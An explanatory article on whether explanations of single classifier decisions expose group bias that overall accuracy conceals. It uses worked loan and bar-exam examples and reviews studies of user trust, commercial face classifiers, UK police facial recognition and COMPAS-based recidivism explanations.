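# Whether explanations of a classifier's decisions reveal group bias that overall accuracy hides

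## Overall accuracy, group bias and explanations of single decisions

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. It might sort loan applicants by whether they are likely to repay or default, online comments by whether they are hateful or harmless, or defendants by whether their risk of committing another crime is high or low. Developers usually build a classifier by machine learning, which means fitting the program to many past cases whose correct category they already know. They then test it on cases they had kept aside. Its overall accuracy is the share of these test cases, from all groups combined, that it classifies correctly. In *Taming the Triangle*, a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy in machine learning, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2025) describe raising accuracy as the core objective in most such work.

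A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still serve one group of people badly. Group bias means a systematic difference between groups, such as women and men or Black and white applicants, in the decisions a classifier makes or in its errors. Someone who sees only the overall accuracy cannot detect this bias. One popular remedy is to explain each decision, such as why the classifier turned down a particular applicant, on the assumption that readers who see the reasons will also see when they are unfair. Researchers have tested this assumption in experiments, some with people reading the explanations and some using computation alone.

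### How an average hides a group

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy within each group, and the weights are the groups' shares of all cases. With two groups, A and B:

overall accuracy = (A's share × accuracy in A) + (B's share × accuracy in B)

Suppose 90% of a bank's loan applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B, and the bank's classifier is right about 95% of A and 75% of B. Its overall accuracy is then 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.93. A classifier that was right about 93% of each group would have the same overall accuracy. Errors in a smaller group affect overall accuracy less. Here, losing ten percentage points of accuracy in group B lowers the total by only one point, and if the bank's classifier were wrong about every applicant in B, its overall accuracy would still be 85.5%.

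High accuracy does not necessarily mean that a classifier has learned much, because one outcome may be far more common than the other. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani built a bar-exam classifier that was 93.7% accurate. Predicting that every candidate would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

### Three ways to measure the bias

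The table below gives invented counts for 1,000 applicants in the bank example. These counts require knowing who would have repaid, which a real bank does not know about the applicants it rejects.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Would repay, approved | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Would repay, refused | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Would default, refused | 285 | 45 | 330 |
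| Would default, approved | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Correct decisions | 855 (95%) | 75 (75%) | 930 (93%) |
| Decision flips when only the group entry changes | 9 (1%) | 12 (12%) | 21 (2.1%) |

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds when every group gets favourable decisions at the same rate. Here the bank approves 585 of the 900 applicants in group A, or 65%, and 35 of the 100 in group B, or 35%, so the classifier misses parity by 30 percentage points. Checking this takes only the decisions, without knowing who would have repaid.

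An error-rate gap is a difference between groups in how often the classifier is wrong. The overall error rate is 5% in group A and 25% in group B. Splitting the errors by type is useful because a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant, while a wrongful approval mostly hurts the bank. Among people who would repay, the bank refuses 30 of 600 in group A (5%) and 20 of 50 in group B (40%). Among people who would default, it approves 15 of 300 in group A (5%) and 5 of 50 in group B (10%). The classifier makes both types of error more often in group B, but most of the harm is to people who would have repaid a loan and are refused one.

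Individual unfairness is how much the output for one case changes when only the group changes. The last row of the table measures it crudely, as the number of applicants whose decision would flip. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), a study of hate-speech detection, uses a finer measure based on the probability that the classifier assigns to its answer. For example, a classifier might give a comment that mentions Muslims a 0.80 probability of being hateful. The probability is 0.55 when "Christians" replaces "Muslims" and 0.65 when "Jews" does. The comment's individual unfairness is 0.20, the difference between the original probability and the average of the other two, 0.60. This measure is a narrow case of the broader principle that similar people should get similar outputs, which can be applied only after somebody decides what makes two people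 similar.

These measures can conflict. A classifier that made no mistakes about the applicants in the table would have no error-rate gaps, but it would still approve 67% of group A and 50% of group B because a larger share of group A repays. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) review theorems showing that demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration (a given score meaning the same likelihood in every group) cannot all hold when the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs.

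### Protected features and proxies

Classifiers base their decisions on features, the separate items of information about a case. A protected feature, such as sex or race, directly states group membership. A proxy feature correlates with group membership without stating it. Popoola and Sheppard give the examples of postcode as a proxy for race and occupation as a proxy for gender.

If the bank removed the group entry from its application form, the last row of the table would fall to zero in every column, because there would be no entry left to change. But the approval rates and errors might hardly change, because the postcode and job title could carry much the same information. A similar issue arose in 2019, when users and journalists suspected that the Apple Card's algorithm set lower credit limits for women than for men whose finances were no better. Gender was not among the algorithm's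 inputs, but Ferry and colleagues point out that a disparity could still arise through correlated features, and that leaving gender out made an audit harder.

### What an explanation of one decision looks like

A per-decision explanation, or local explanation, concerns a classifier's output for one case, such as a bank's refusal of an applicant. It can take several forms.

Feature attribution gives each feature a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. The two dominant methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to those outputs, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The weights in that sum are the explanation. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among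 players who earned it together. Suppose the classifier's average output is a 0.60 chance of approval. With only the applicant's income filled in, the expected output is 0.50; with only the debts, 0.40; with both, 0.20. Income lowers the output by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.20 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, −0.15. The same calculation gives −0.25 for debt. The two add up to −0.40, the difference between the average output and the output for this applicant. With more features, SHAP averages over every order in which they could come.

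A what-if statement (or counterfactual explanation) gives a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as "With £3,000 more in yearly income, this applicant would have got the loan." An explanation by similar cases shows the past applicants whose records are most similar to this applicant's, and what happened to their loans. A rule gives a condition under which the classifier nearly always makes the same decision, such as "if debts exceed half of income and the applicant has held the job for under a year, refuse".

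Bias could show up in any of these explanations. The attribution might assign a large negative number to "group B". The what-if statement might be that the same applicant would have got the loan if they had been in group A, which would be an example of individual unfairness.

### Four steps from an explanation to a fairer decision

The hopeful argument rests on pictures like that one. Its supporters seldom spell it out, but it needs four steps:

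1. The explanation contains evidence of the bias.
2. The people who read it notice that evidence.
3. Their trust in the classifier falls where it should, for a biased classifier and not for a fair one.
4. The decisions they make with the classifier's help become fairer.

The argument has wide support in research on explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops these methods. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 survey, says that the methods can help uncover bias in predictions and thus ensure decisions that are fair to everyone concerned. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) concludes that explainability "strongly supports" fairness. Policy documents offer similar support. In *Beyond XAI*, Pi (2023) reports that of 28 sets of AI principles that deal with explainability, 26 also deal explicitly with fairness. Some technical results support the first step of the argument,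 that explanations can uncover bias. Wang and colleagues cite one study in which LIME showed that a biased model relied on gendered words, and another in which SHAP gave high importance to gender and race in models known to be biased.

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2023), by Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, is the closest examination of such claims. They searched for articles published from 2016 onwards, narrowed 1,003 records to 122, followed citations from those to reach 175, and sorted the claims they found into seven types. The vaguest is that explanations help to achieve fairness, without specifying which kind or for whom; one example describes explainability as the capacity to "guarantee fairness". The other six are more specific claims that explanations help people report on formal measures of fairness, trace the sources of unfairness, reduce it, judge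 for themselves whether a system is fair, see the system as fairer, or apply their own idea of fairness to its output.

Deck and colleagues found most of this literature optimistic and much of that optimism misplaced. Many claims were too vague to test. Others rested on the assumption, made without giving a reason, that something is unfair, typically any use of a protected feature. Some depended on explanation methods doing things they cannot do. They recommend treating explanation as one tool among many.

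Their objections apply mainly to the first step. A low attribution on a protected feature does not guarantee demographic parity, although some of the articles they reviewed assumed it did. Proxies can carry the group information while the protected feature scores close to zero, and LIME and SHAP do not account for correlations between features. The groups may also have different base rates, or frequencies of the outcome. In the bank's table, two thirds of group A would repay and half of group B, so a classifier that ignored the group and predicted repayment perfectly would approve the two groups at different rates. To equalise the rates, the bank would have to take the group into account. The attribution for "group B" can therefore be zero even when the gap in approval rates is wide, and a large attribution could come from a correction that narrows the gap.

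Use of a protected feature is not necessarily a bad sign. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardised tests used to predict success at college. Students with money can pay for training and resit the exam, so the same score may mean different things for different groups, and a classifier that is given the group can allow for this. Someone who treats every non-zero attribution on race or sex as proof of discrimination would mistake this adjustment for discrimination.

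Explanations of single decisions have a simpler limitation, which would remain even if every attribution were perfect. Wang and colleagues distinguish individual unfairness, which is a property of one case, from demographic parity and error-rate gaps, which are properties of a collection of cases. The explanation of a single refusal includes neither the approval rate of the applicant's group nor the fact that this applicant would have repaid. One of the 20 good borrowers in group B whom the bank turned down might receive an accurate explanation that lists debts and income and gives no sign of a mistake. Finding a 40% rate of wrongful refusal requires counting across applicants.

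Explanation tools could also do that counting, but some have not offered it. Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021), in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, drew up a checklist of functions that would help a user find bias and applied it to LIME, the toolkit AI Explainability 360 and the built-in explanations of two simpler kinds of model. None of the four let the user mark a feature as sensitive and see its effect on performance, and only AI Explainability 360 was credited with checking whether accuracy was equitable. The checklist recorded whether a function existed but not how well it worked, and the tools may have changed in the five years since. Cickovic and Serafino, in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the blog Bank Underground, raise the more lasting concern that attribution feels intuitive but relies on strict assumptions about the data that rarely hold. An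 explanation may also misrepresent what the classifier computes. For this reason, Popoola and Sheppard argue that no method limited to inputs and outputs can certify a classifier as fair.

Even when an explanation contains evidence of group bias, a reader has to recognise it. Someone who knows which groups live in which neighbourhoods can recognise that a large attribution on postcode may matter, but other readers probably won't. The provider that chooses the explanation may also prefer that nobody notices. Deck and colleagues describe an experimental study in which John-Mathews shows that providers have an incentive to choose the explanation with the least "denunciatory power", meaning the least capacity to expose an unfair incident.

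The third step is hard to reconcile with much of what supporters hope for. The 2025 survey that credits explanations with uncovering bias also lists greater trust and greater willingness to adopt the systems among their benefits. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) treats explanations as a key means of raising perceived fairness, which is how fair people say a classifier is. If a classifier is biased, trust and perceived fairness ought to fall. Deck and colleagues found mixed evidence. Starke and co-authors report that perceived fairness dropped when explanations helped people understand a biased distribution, but Angerschmid and co-authors found that explanations can raise trust and perceived fairness even when the scenario has presented the system as unfair. Shulner-Tal and co-authors found that perceptions depended mostly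 on whether the outcome was favourable. Deck and colleagues think the sensible aim is appropriate perception, which means that people think a system fair if and only if it is.

Suppose a loan officer sees the bias, rightly distrusts the classifier and wants to correct its decisions. In the bank's table, 20 of the 65 refusals in group B are wrong and 45 are correct. Approving all 65 applicants would fix the 20 errors, but everyone in the group would then have a loan, including the 50 people who will default, and accuracy in group B would drop from 75% to 50%. Knowing that the classifier is biased does not by itself help the officer tell the wrong refusals from the correct ones. Deck and colleagues judged the evidence for practical benefits at this stage to be limited, and they warn that a human reviewer may merely lend legitimacy to the classifier's decisions.

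Experiments test only some of these steps. In the detection part of their study, Wang and colleagues compare explanations with individual unfairness by computation, without human readers, so the results bear only on the first step. Correll and colleagues recorded what people noticed, how much they trusted the classifier and how often they went along with it, but not whether their decisions became fairer. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tests the last step by measuring the accuracy and group gaps of participants' own parole decisions.

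## A bar-exam classifier that is 93.7% accurate and fails every Black man

Law graduates in the United States take the bar exam to qualify as lawyers, and most pass. Correll, Havens and Nourani built a classifier that predicts the result using a single rule, that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass. Its predictions are correct for 93.7% of candidates, an accuracy that seems respectable without knowledge of the rule.

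### How the rule reaches 93.7%

Predicting that everyone will pass the bar exam is 94.8% accurate. The rule makes the same prediction for everyone except Black men, all of whom it predicts will fail. This makes it wrong about each Black man who passes and right about each one who fails, and its overall accuracy is only 1.1 percentage points lower.

The table uses an illustrative population of 10,000 candidates. Its counts are one possible set that fits both of the study's accuracy figures, not the study's own data.

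| | Black men | Everyone else | All candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 |
| Pass, and the classifier predicts a pass | 0 | 9,300 | 9,300 |
| Pass, but the classifier predicts a fail | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Fail, and the classifier predicts a fail | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Fail, but the classifier predicts a pass | 0 | 450 | 450 |
| Correct predictions | 70 (28%) | 9,300 (95.4%) | 9,370 (93.7%) |

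Predicting a pass for everyone would be right for the 9,480 of 10,000 candidates who do pass. The classifier instead predicts that every Black man fails, so it is wrong about the 180 who pass and right about the 70 who fail. That gives 9,480 − 180 + 70 = 9,370 correct predictions, or 93.7%. Its accuracy is 28% for Black men and about 95% for everyone else, but Black men are only 2.5% of the candidates, so their 28% has little effect on the overall figure.

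On all three measures from the bank example, the bias is about as large as it could be. The classifier predicts failure for every Black man and success for everyone else, so it misses demographic parity by 100 percentage points. Among candidates who pass, it wrongly predicts failure for every Black man and no one else. Among those who fail, it wrongly predicts success for everyone except Black men. It is also individually unfair, because changing either the race or the sex on a Black man's record would flip his prediction.

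Other populations would also fit the two accuracy figures and would change the 28%, but in all of them the rule is wrong about more than half of Black men. The 1.1-point loss means that in every 10,000 candidates, 110 more Black men pass the exam than fail it, and the rule is wrong about all those who pass. Only 520 candidates in 10,000 fail. Even if all 520 were Black men, another 630 Black men would pass, and the rule would be right about 520 out of 1,150, or 45%.

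That calculation requires knowing the rule. Someone who had only the overall figures could at least compare the 93.7% with the 94.8%, and check how often the classifier is right when it predicts failure. In the illustrative population, 180 of its 250 predictions of failure are wrong. But neither check reveals that the people it wrongly fails are all Black men.

Even a breakdown by group can hide most of the problem if the groups are too broad. Suppose that half of the candidates are men, and that failure is equally common among all candidates other than Black men. The classifier is then 92.0% accurate for men and 95.4% accurate for women. A reader might dismiss the 3.4-point gap, or look for a cause that affects men in general.

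### How people responded to the classifier

Correll and colleagues tested reactions to this classifier with 83 crowdsourced participants, who each saw eight profiles. The researchers compared three amounts of information and measured how often people agreed with the classifier, how much they trusted it, how fair they thought it was, and whether they noticed its bias. The extra information was accurate but superfluous or irrelevant. The paper's title uses the term "trust junk" for material like this, which can raise confidence in a model without giving a good reason for it.

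The researchers conclude that such material can lead people to trust a model without justification, and to view it favourably in other ways, even when it is plainly discriminatory. This goes against the third step of the hopeful argument for explanations, that people will trust a classifier less if it is biased.

The results on perceived fairness are narrower. Participants gave several fairness ratings, and only the one about race differed significantly (by more than chance would usually produce) with the amount of information. That rating matters a good deal because race is half of the classifier's rule, but testing several ratings makes it more likely that at least one will differ by chance.

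The lack of significant differences in the other fairness ratings is also weak evidence, because the study was small. If the 83 participants were divided evenly, about 28 people received each amount of information. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a questionnaire. The study would probably have missed a moderate effect of the extra information on those ratings.

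It is also hard to say how much of the effect came from people being impressed by an accuracy figure like 93.7%. One condition added accuracy statistics, but the design only weakly isolates their effect. A better experiment would give two groups identical material except for the accuracy figure. It could also give a third group the 94.8% for comparison, to test whether people realise what it implies.

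The study also doesn't show how people would react to a good explanation, because no condition showed what drove the classifier's predictions. A faithful feature attribution for one of the Black men would have put all the weight on race and sex, and participants might have rejected the classifier immediately. The study is therefore evidence about how people react to accurate information that omits the reason for a decision. A provider could easily publish such information and call it an explanation.

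### Does an accurate classifier seem fair?

An accuracy figure may make a classifier seem fairer, because many people treat accuracy as part of fairness. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, describes work by Shin and Park in which people understood a fair algorithm mainly as non-discriminatory, impartial and accurate. The review also covers a study of which features people think an algorithm can fairly use. Respondents thought it fairest to use a feature that makes the algorithm more accurate, and least fair to use one that increases the disparity in outcomes.

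The bar-exam classifier does badly by both of those standards. Its use of race and sex makes it 1.1 points less accurate than predicting a pass for everyone, and creates the whole disparity. But the 93.7% accuracy looks good, and a person who sees only that figure has no information about the disparity. If they call the classifier fair, they may be judging reasonably from poor evidence.

Direct tests of this are scarce. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019) examined which mathematical definition of fairness best matches lay people's judgements when they compare two predictive models. The models in each pair had similar accuracy, and the researchers left the role of accuracy to future work. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) does vary accuracy, but it gives participants a separate figure for each racial group, which shows them the differences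 that an overall figure would hide.

*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) suggests that people's own results may matter more than either kind of figure. In its experiment, people thought an algorithm fairer when it decided in their favour, and this effect was larger than the effect of telling them that its error rates were very biased. The bar-exam classifier predicts success for 97.5% of the illustrative population. If candidates judged it mainly by the predictions about themselves, nearly all of them would have a reason to think it fair, and the complaints would come from the other 2.5%. Correll and colleagues' participants were judging predictions about other people, so this should not have influenced them.

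### An earlier experiment on accuracy and trust

There is better evidence that accuracy affects trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to imagine running a company's social media accounts and having to pick out offensive tweets. Of 327 participants, 286 gave usable answers. Each participant sorted 15 tweets by hand, then 15 described as "very similar" with a classifier's labels attached. The second set was actually the same tweets, so the researchers could see when a label had changed somebody's mind.

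The researchers used three classifiers, which labelled 97%, 76% and 3% of test tweets correctly. They made the least accurate one by training a classifier of the same design as the most accurate one on reversed labels. Some participants saw the four words that had most influenced the classifier's decision highlighted in colour, others saw four random words highlighted, and the rest saw no explanation. To check that highlighting the influential words was faithful to the classifiers' decisions, the researchers deleted everything except those four words and ran the classifiers again. The classifiers gave the same label at least 97% of the time, compared with 72% to 77% when the four words were random.

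Each participant saw one combination and then filled in a 19-item questionnaire about trust. The average scores were:

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected people's reported trust the most, and explanations never raised it. Both kinds of highlighting lowered trust in the best classifier. The researchers suggest that people expect a program to reason as they do and are disappointed when they see which words it relied on. For the 76% classifier, only highlighting random words lowered trust.

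Participants also rated how predictable the classifiers were. The best and worst classifiers are equally predictable, since one always gives the opposite label to the other. Yet people who saw no explanations rated the accurate one 3.2 for predictability and the inaccurate one 2.1. Their opinion of a classifier's accuracy seems to have influenced how predictable they thought it was. It could also influence how fair they think a classifier is, although Papenmeier and colleagues did not ask about fairness.

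People's behaviour did not match their questionnaire answers. The researchers counted how often participants gave up a correct answer because the classifier had given a wrong one. With the 97% classifier, this happened in 36% of the possible cases when people saw the influential words and in 6% when they saw no explanation. So the faithful explanation went with lower reported trust but more willingness to follow a mistake. The 97% classifier makes so few mistakes that a participant typically had one chance to follow one, and the researchers describe the behavioural results as ambiguous and highly variable. The difference is still a reason not to use a trust questionnaire to measure reliance, which is how often people follow a classifier's output in their own decisions.

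Papenmeier and colleagues found that faithful explanations could not trick people into trusting a bad classifier, but that classifier was wrong about nearly everything, and participants were checking it on tweets they had just judged themselves. A classifier that fails one small group gives people much less to notice. In the illustrative bar-exam population, a random set of 15 candidates would include no Black men about two times in three (0.975¹⁵ ≈ 0.68), and all 15 predictions would then be "pass". A reviewer would need to look at about 120 candidates to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one prediction of failure.

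The difference between the tasks might also explain why extra information raised trust in the bar-exam study but highlighting did not raise it here. A random word is obviously a silly reason to call a tweet offensive, while accurate facts that are irrelevant to the decision are harder to object to.

### Group gaps in commercial and police systems

Correll and colleagues' classifier is deliberately crude, and an organisation would be unlikely to adopt its rule openly. But classifiers in real use have had large group gaps behind good overall figures, and one of them happened to have the same overall accuracy of 93.7%. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that classify a face in a photograph as female or male. They assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and labelled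 each by sex and by skin type, using a scale from dermatology. They ran the tests in the spring of 2017, with these results:

| Accuracy | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 93.7% | 90.0% | 87.9% |
| Darker-skinned women | 79.2% | 65.5% | 65.3% |
| Darker-skinned men | 94.0% | 99.3% | 88.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 98.3% | 94.0% | 92.9% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 100% | 99.2% | 99.7% |

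Darker-skinned women accounted for 21.3% of the people in the photographs but more than 60% of each program's errors. As with the bar exam, the worst results were for people with a particular combination of two characteristics. Face++ correctly classified 83.5% of darker-skinned people and 78.7% of women, but only 65.5% of darker-skinned women. Its accuracy for darker-skinned men was excellent.

To test whether worse photographs from the African countries could explain the errors, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where image quality was more consistent and skin types ranged widely. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and made no other errors.

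The overall figures would have been even higher on a more typical test set. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the six countries to balance sexes and skin types. In IJB-A, a US government set of face photographs from 2015, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If Microsoft's accuracy for each group had stayed the same, its overall accuracy on people in those proportions would have been about 97.8%.

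These programs are now old, and guessing someone's sex from a portrait is not usually a high-stakes decision. But according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the study prompted the US standards agency NIST to begin assessing face recognition for differences between demographic groups in late 2019.

A more recent case involves the software with which British police search about 19 million custody photographs for a suspect's face. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of it with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. The software scores how similar two faces are and returns the photographs that score above a threshold. If the volunteer has a photograph in the database, the software should find it. If not, it should return nothing.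 The laboratory measured both, and the results at a threshold of 0.8 were:

| | Finds the person, if in the database | Returns someone else, if not |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| Black women | 99.4% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 98.9% | 0.4% |
| Asian women | 99.2% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 99.6% | 5.3% |
| White women | 98.6% | 0.1% |
| White men | 98.8% | 0.0% |

The main problem is that the 99.0% leaves out the type of error with the large gap, not that it averages across groups. Breaking it down by group would show nothing wrong, since the software finds Black women slightly more often than white men. The 9.9% comes from only 60 Black women and has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could be several points higher or lower, but the difference between Black women and Black men is far too large to attribute to chance.

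Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match in the test but created a gap in correct matches, with the software finding 83.0% of the Black men who were in the database and 99.0% of the Asian men. The National Physical Laboratory also points out that a false match harms the person in the database, who might become a suspect, rather than the person whose photograph the police are searching for. It calculates that the choice of whom to search for can affect the ethnic mix of the results more than the software's bias does.

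The Home Office's account of the test, *Summary* (2025), gives a success rate of "over 99%" but no figure for the bias, which it says occurs "in a limited set of circumstances". It adds that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check any match before the police act on it. Those checks may catch a wrong match, but an officer can't tell from one search result that false matches are more common for Black women.

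The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, that it had heard about the bias only the week before. Some police forces had known for longer. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the system despite its known bias, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

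The Home Office has since bought a replacement, which it says the police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that problems with bias remained, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian story. The inspectors also found that some investigators did not know they had to make further enquiries before acting on a match.

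## What the explanation of one decision can show: recidivism predictions explained in four ways

Correll and colleagues left feature-importance scores out of their displays because the scores show that the bar-exam classifier relies on race and gender. An attribution for a single decision shows this less reliably, because what it reveals depends on which person the decision is about. The bar-exam rule is simple enough to work this out by hand. The same problem affects an early experiment on predicting recidivism (committing another crime).

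### Attributions for the bar-exam classifier

Assume that 5% of candidates are Black, that half of all candidates are men, and that race and sex are independent. Black men are then 2.5% of all candidates. If the output is 1 for a predicted pass and 0 for a predicted failure, the average output is 0.975.

SHAP starts from the expected output when only some features are known. When only "Black" is known, the expected output is 0.50, because half of Black candidates are women, and the classifier passes them. When only "man" is known, it is 0.95, because the classifier rejects the 5% of men who are Black. In the table, "white" means everyone who is not Black.

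| Features filled in | Black man | White woman |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Race only | 0.50 | 1 |
| Sex only | 0.95 | 1 |
| Race and sex | 0 | 1 |

For the Black man, race lowers the output by 0.475 if it comes first (from 0.975 to 0.50) and by 0.95 if it comes second (from 0.95 to 0). Its attribution is the average of the two, −0.7125. Sex lowers the output by 0.025 if it comes first and by 0.50 if it comes second, so its attribution is −0.2625. The two attributions add up to −0.975, the difference between his output of 0, a predicted failure, and the average output. His grades get an attribution of zero because the rule never uses them.

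For the white woman, each feature raises the output by 0.025 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second. Race and sex therefore get +0.0125 each. The same method gives the attributions for the other two kinds of candidate:

| Candidate | Share of candidates | Race | Sex | Single change that would flip the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | 2.5% | −0.71 | −0.26 | Race or sex |
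| Black woman | 2.5% | −0.24 | +0.26 | Sex |
| White man | 47.5% | +0.04 | −0.01 | Race |
| White woman | 47.5% | +0.01 | +0.01 | None |

The bias is clear in the Black man's explanation but barely visible in the white woman's. Someone who read only hers might feel reassured, because both protected features have attributions close to zero.

The sizes of the attributions can also mislead. The Black man's attribution for race is almost three times his attribution for sex, but the rule treats the two alike. The attribution for race is larger only because Black candidates are rarer than men. If half of the candidates were Black, both attributions would be −0.375 under the same rule.

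### The chance of reading a revealing explanation

Each participant in the bar-exam study saw eight profiles. If eight candidates are drawn at random, the chance of at least one Black man is 1 − 0.975⁸, or about 18%. Black women's attributions are also large enough to make a reader suspicious, and the chance of at least one Black candidate of either sex is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. So about two readers in three would see eight explanations in which race and sex hardly seem to matter.

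What-if statements do much better here. Changing a white man's race to Black would be enough to flip his prediction, and a what-if statement would mention that. Only white women have no single change that would flip their prediction. In a random draw of eight candidates, at least one would have a revealing what-if statement more than 99% of the time. But this works only if the reader also gets statements for favourable predictions. If an organisation explained only its predictions of failure, it would have nothing to explain in most draws of eight, and the chance of a revealing statement would fall back to 18%.

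### What a correct explanation leaves out

An explanation can be accurate without showing that the decision is wrong, as with the good borrowers in the earlier bank example. This can hide group bias even in a classifier that never uses group membership. Suppose another bank's classifier uses only income, refusing everyone who earns less than £25,000 and approving the other 70% of applicants. For every refused applicant in either group, the attribution is −0.70 for income and zero for everything else. Now suppose that 20% of the people refused in group A would have repaid, compared with 60% in group B, perhaps because low earners in group B more often have relatives who help them with repayments. The refusals are wrong three times as often in group B, but the explanations are accurate and identical for both groups.

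Deck and colleagues call this pattern differential subgroup validity and also give standardised college tests as an example. Hate speech is another example, because abusive language varies with the group it targets. To reduce its errors in group B, the bank's classifier would probably have to start using group membership, which would then have a non-zero attribution.

A negative attribution for a protected feature also doesn't mean that the group gets worse decisions. The Black woman in the table has −0.24 for race, yet the classifier predicts a pass for every Black woman. A group can also get worse decisions when the attribution is positive. Suppose a college's classifier adds three points to the test scores of applicants in group B, who score ten points lower on average. Group membership then counts in each applicant's favour, but group B still gets in less often. The size of the gap depends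 on how many applicants in each group are close to the cut-off.

Another problem with what-if statements about race is that they change race and hold everything else fixed. A defendant's number of previous convictions stays the same, even if race affected how often the police stopped him. Deck and colleagues cite Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who question whether such comparisons are valid. They argue that these methods take parts of what a category like sex means socially and treat them as separate effects of it. Even if the comparison is valid, it shows only the classifier's direct use of race.

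### One defendant, four explanations

The recidivism experiment took its four styles of explanation from *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018). Binns and colleagues wrote explanations by hand for fictional decisions, such as a refused loan or a frozen bank account, and asked people how fair the decisions were. In an online study, 325 participants each saw either one style throughout or no explanation, and the style made little difference to their answers. The style did matter when another 65 people compared all four for the same applicant, and explanations based on similar cases tended to make decisions seem less fair. Binns and colleagues did not vary whether the algorithm was biased, so they could not test whether any style exposes bias.

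Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, used a real classifier with a known bias. Their data covered defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had been scored by COMPAS, a commercial program that helps judges estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS often overestimated the risk of Black defendants. The researchers trained their own classifier on five features: race, age, whether the charge was a felony, number of prior convictions, and whether the defendant had a juvenile conviction. For simplicity, they kept only defendants whom the data listed as African-American or Caucasian.

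The researchers trained two versions of the classifier, one on the raw data and the other on data processed with a method that reduces racial bias while penalising large changes to anyone's record. The first version classified 67.1% of test cases correctly and the second 67.6%, so overall accuracy would not have helped anyone tell which was more biased.

Both versions were logistic regressions, which add up weights for a defendant's features and convert the total into a probability of reoffending. The weight for being African-American was 0.177 in the raw-data version and −0.036 in the processed one. A weight of 0.177 multiplies the odds of reoffending by about 1.19, so race can change the prediction only when the probability is already very close to 50%. If a white defendant's probability is 48%, a Black defendant with the same record has about 52%, and the prediction changes from "not likely"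 to "likely". If the white defendant's probability is 30%, the Black defendant's is about 34%, and the prediction stays the same.

Changing race alone flipped the raw-data version's prediction in 23 of 1,015 test cases, or about 2.3%. Its confidence in those 23 predictions averaged 52% and never exceeded 54%. The 2.3% is a measure of individual unfairness. The gap between how often the classifier predicts reoffending for Black and for white defendants could be much larger, because the groups may also differ in age and prior convictions.

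The four styles look quite different when applied to the same person. Dodge and colleagues give the example of Iliana, an African-American defendant aged 18 to 29 on a misdemeanour charge, with a juvenile conviction but no other prior convictions. The raw-data version predicted that she was likely to reoffend. The table shortens the explanations for her case.

| Style | Scope | Part of Iliana's explanation |
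|---|---|---|
| Input influence | Global | African-American "+", Caucasian "0"; aged 18–29 "++++", aged 30–39 "+" |
| Demographic | Global | 55% of African-Americans and 40% of Caucasians in the training data reoffended |
| Sensitivity (what-if) | Local | If Iliana had been Caucasian, or older than 39, the prediction would have been "not likely" |
| Case-based | Local | Of ten identical people in the training data, six reoffended |

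A global explanation describes the classifier or its training data in general. Input influence is similar to feature attribution, except that the weights are the same for every defendant. Input influence shows that race counts toward the prediction, but a reader would have to work out whether a different race would have changed the prediction for Iliana, which the what-if statement shows directly.

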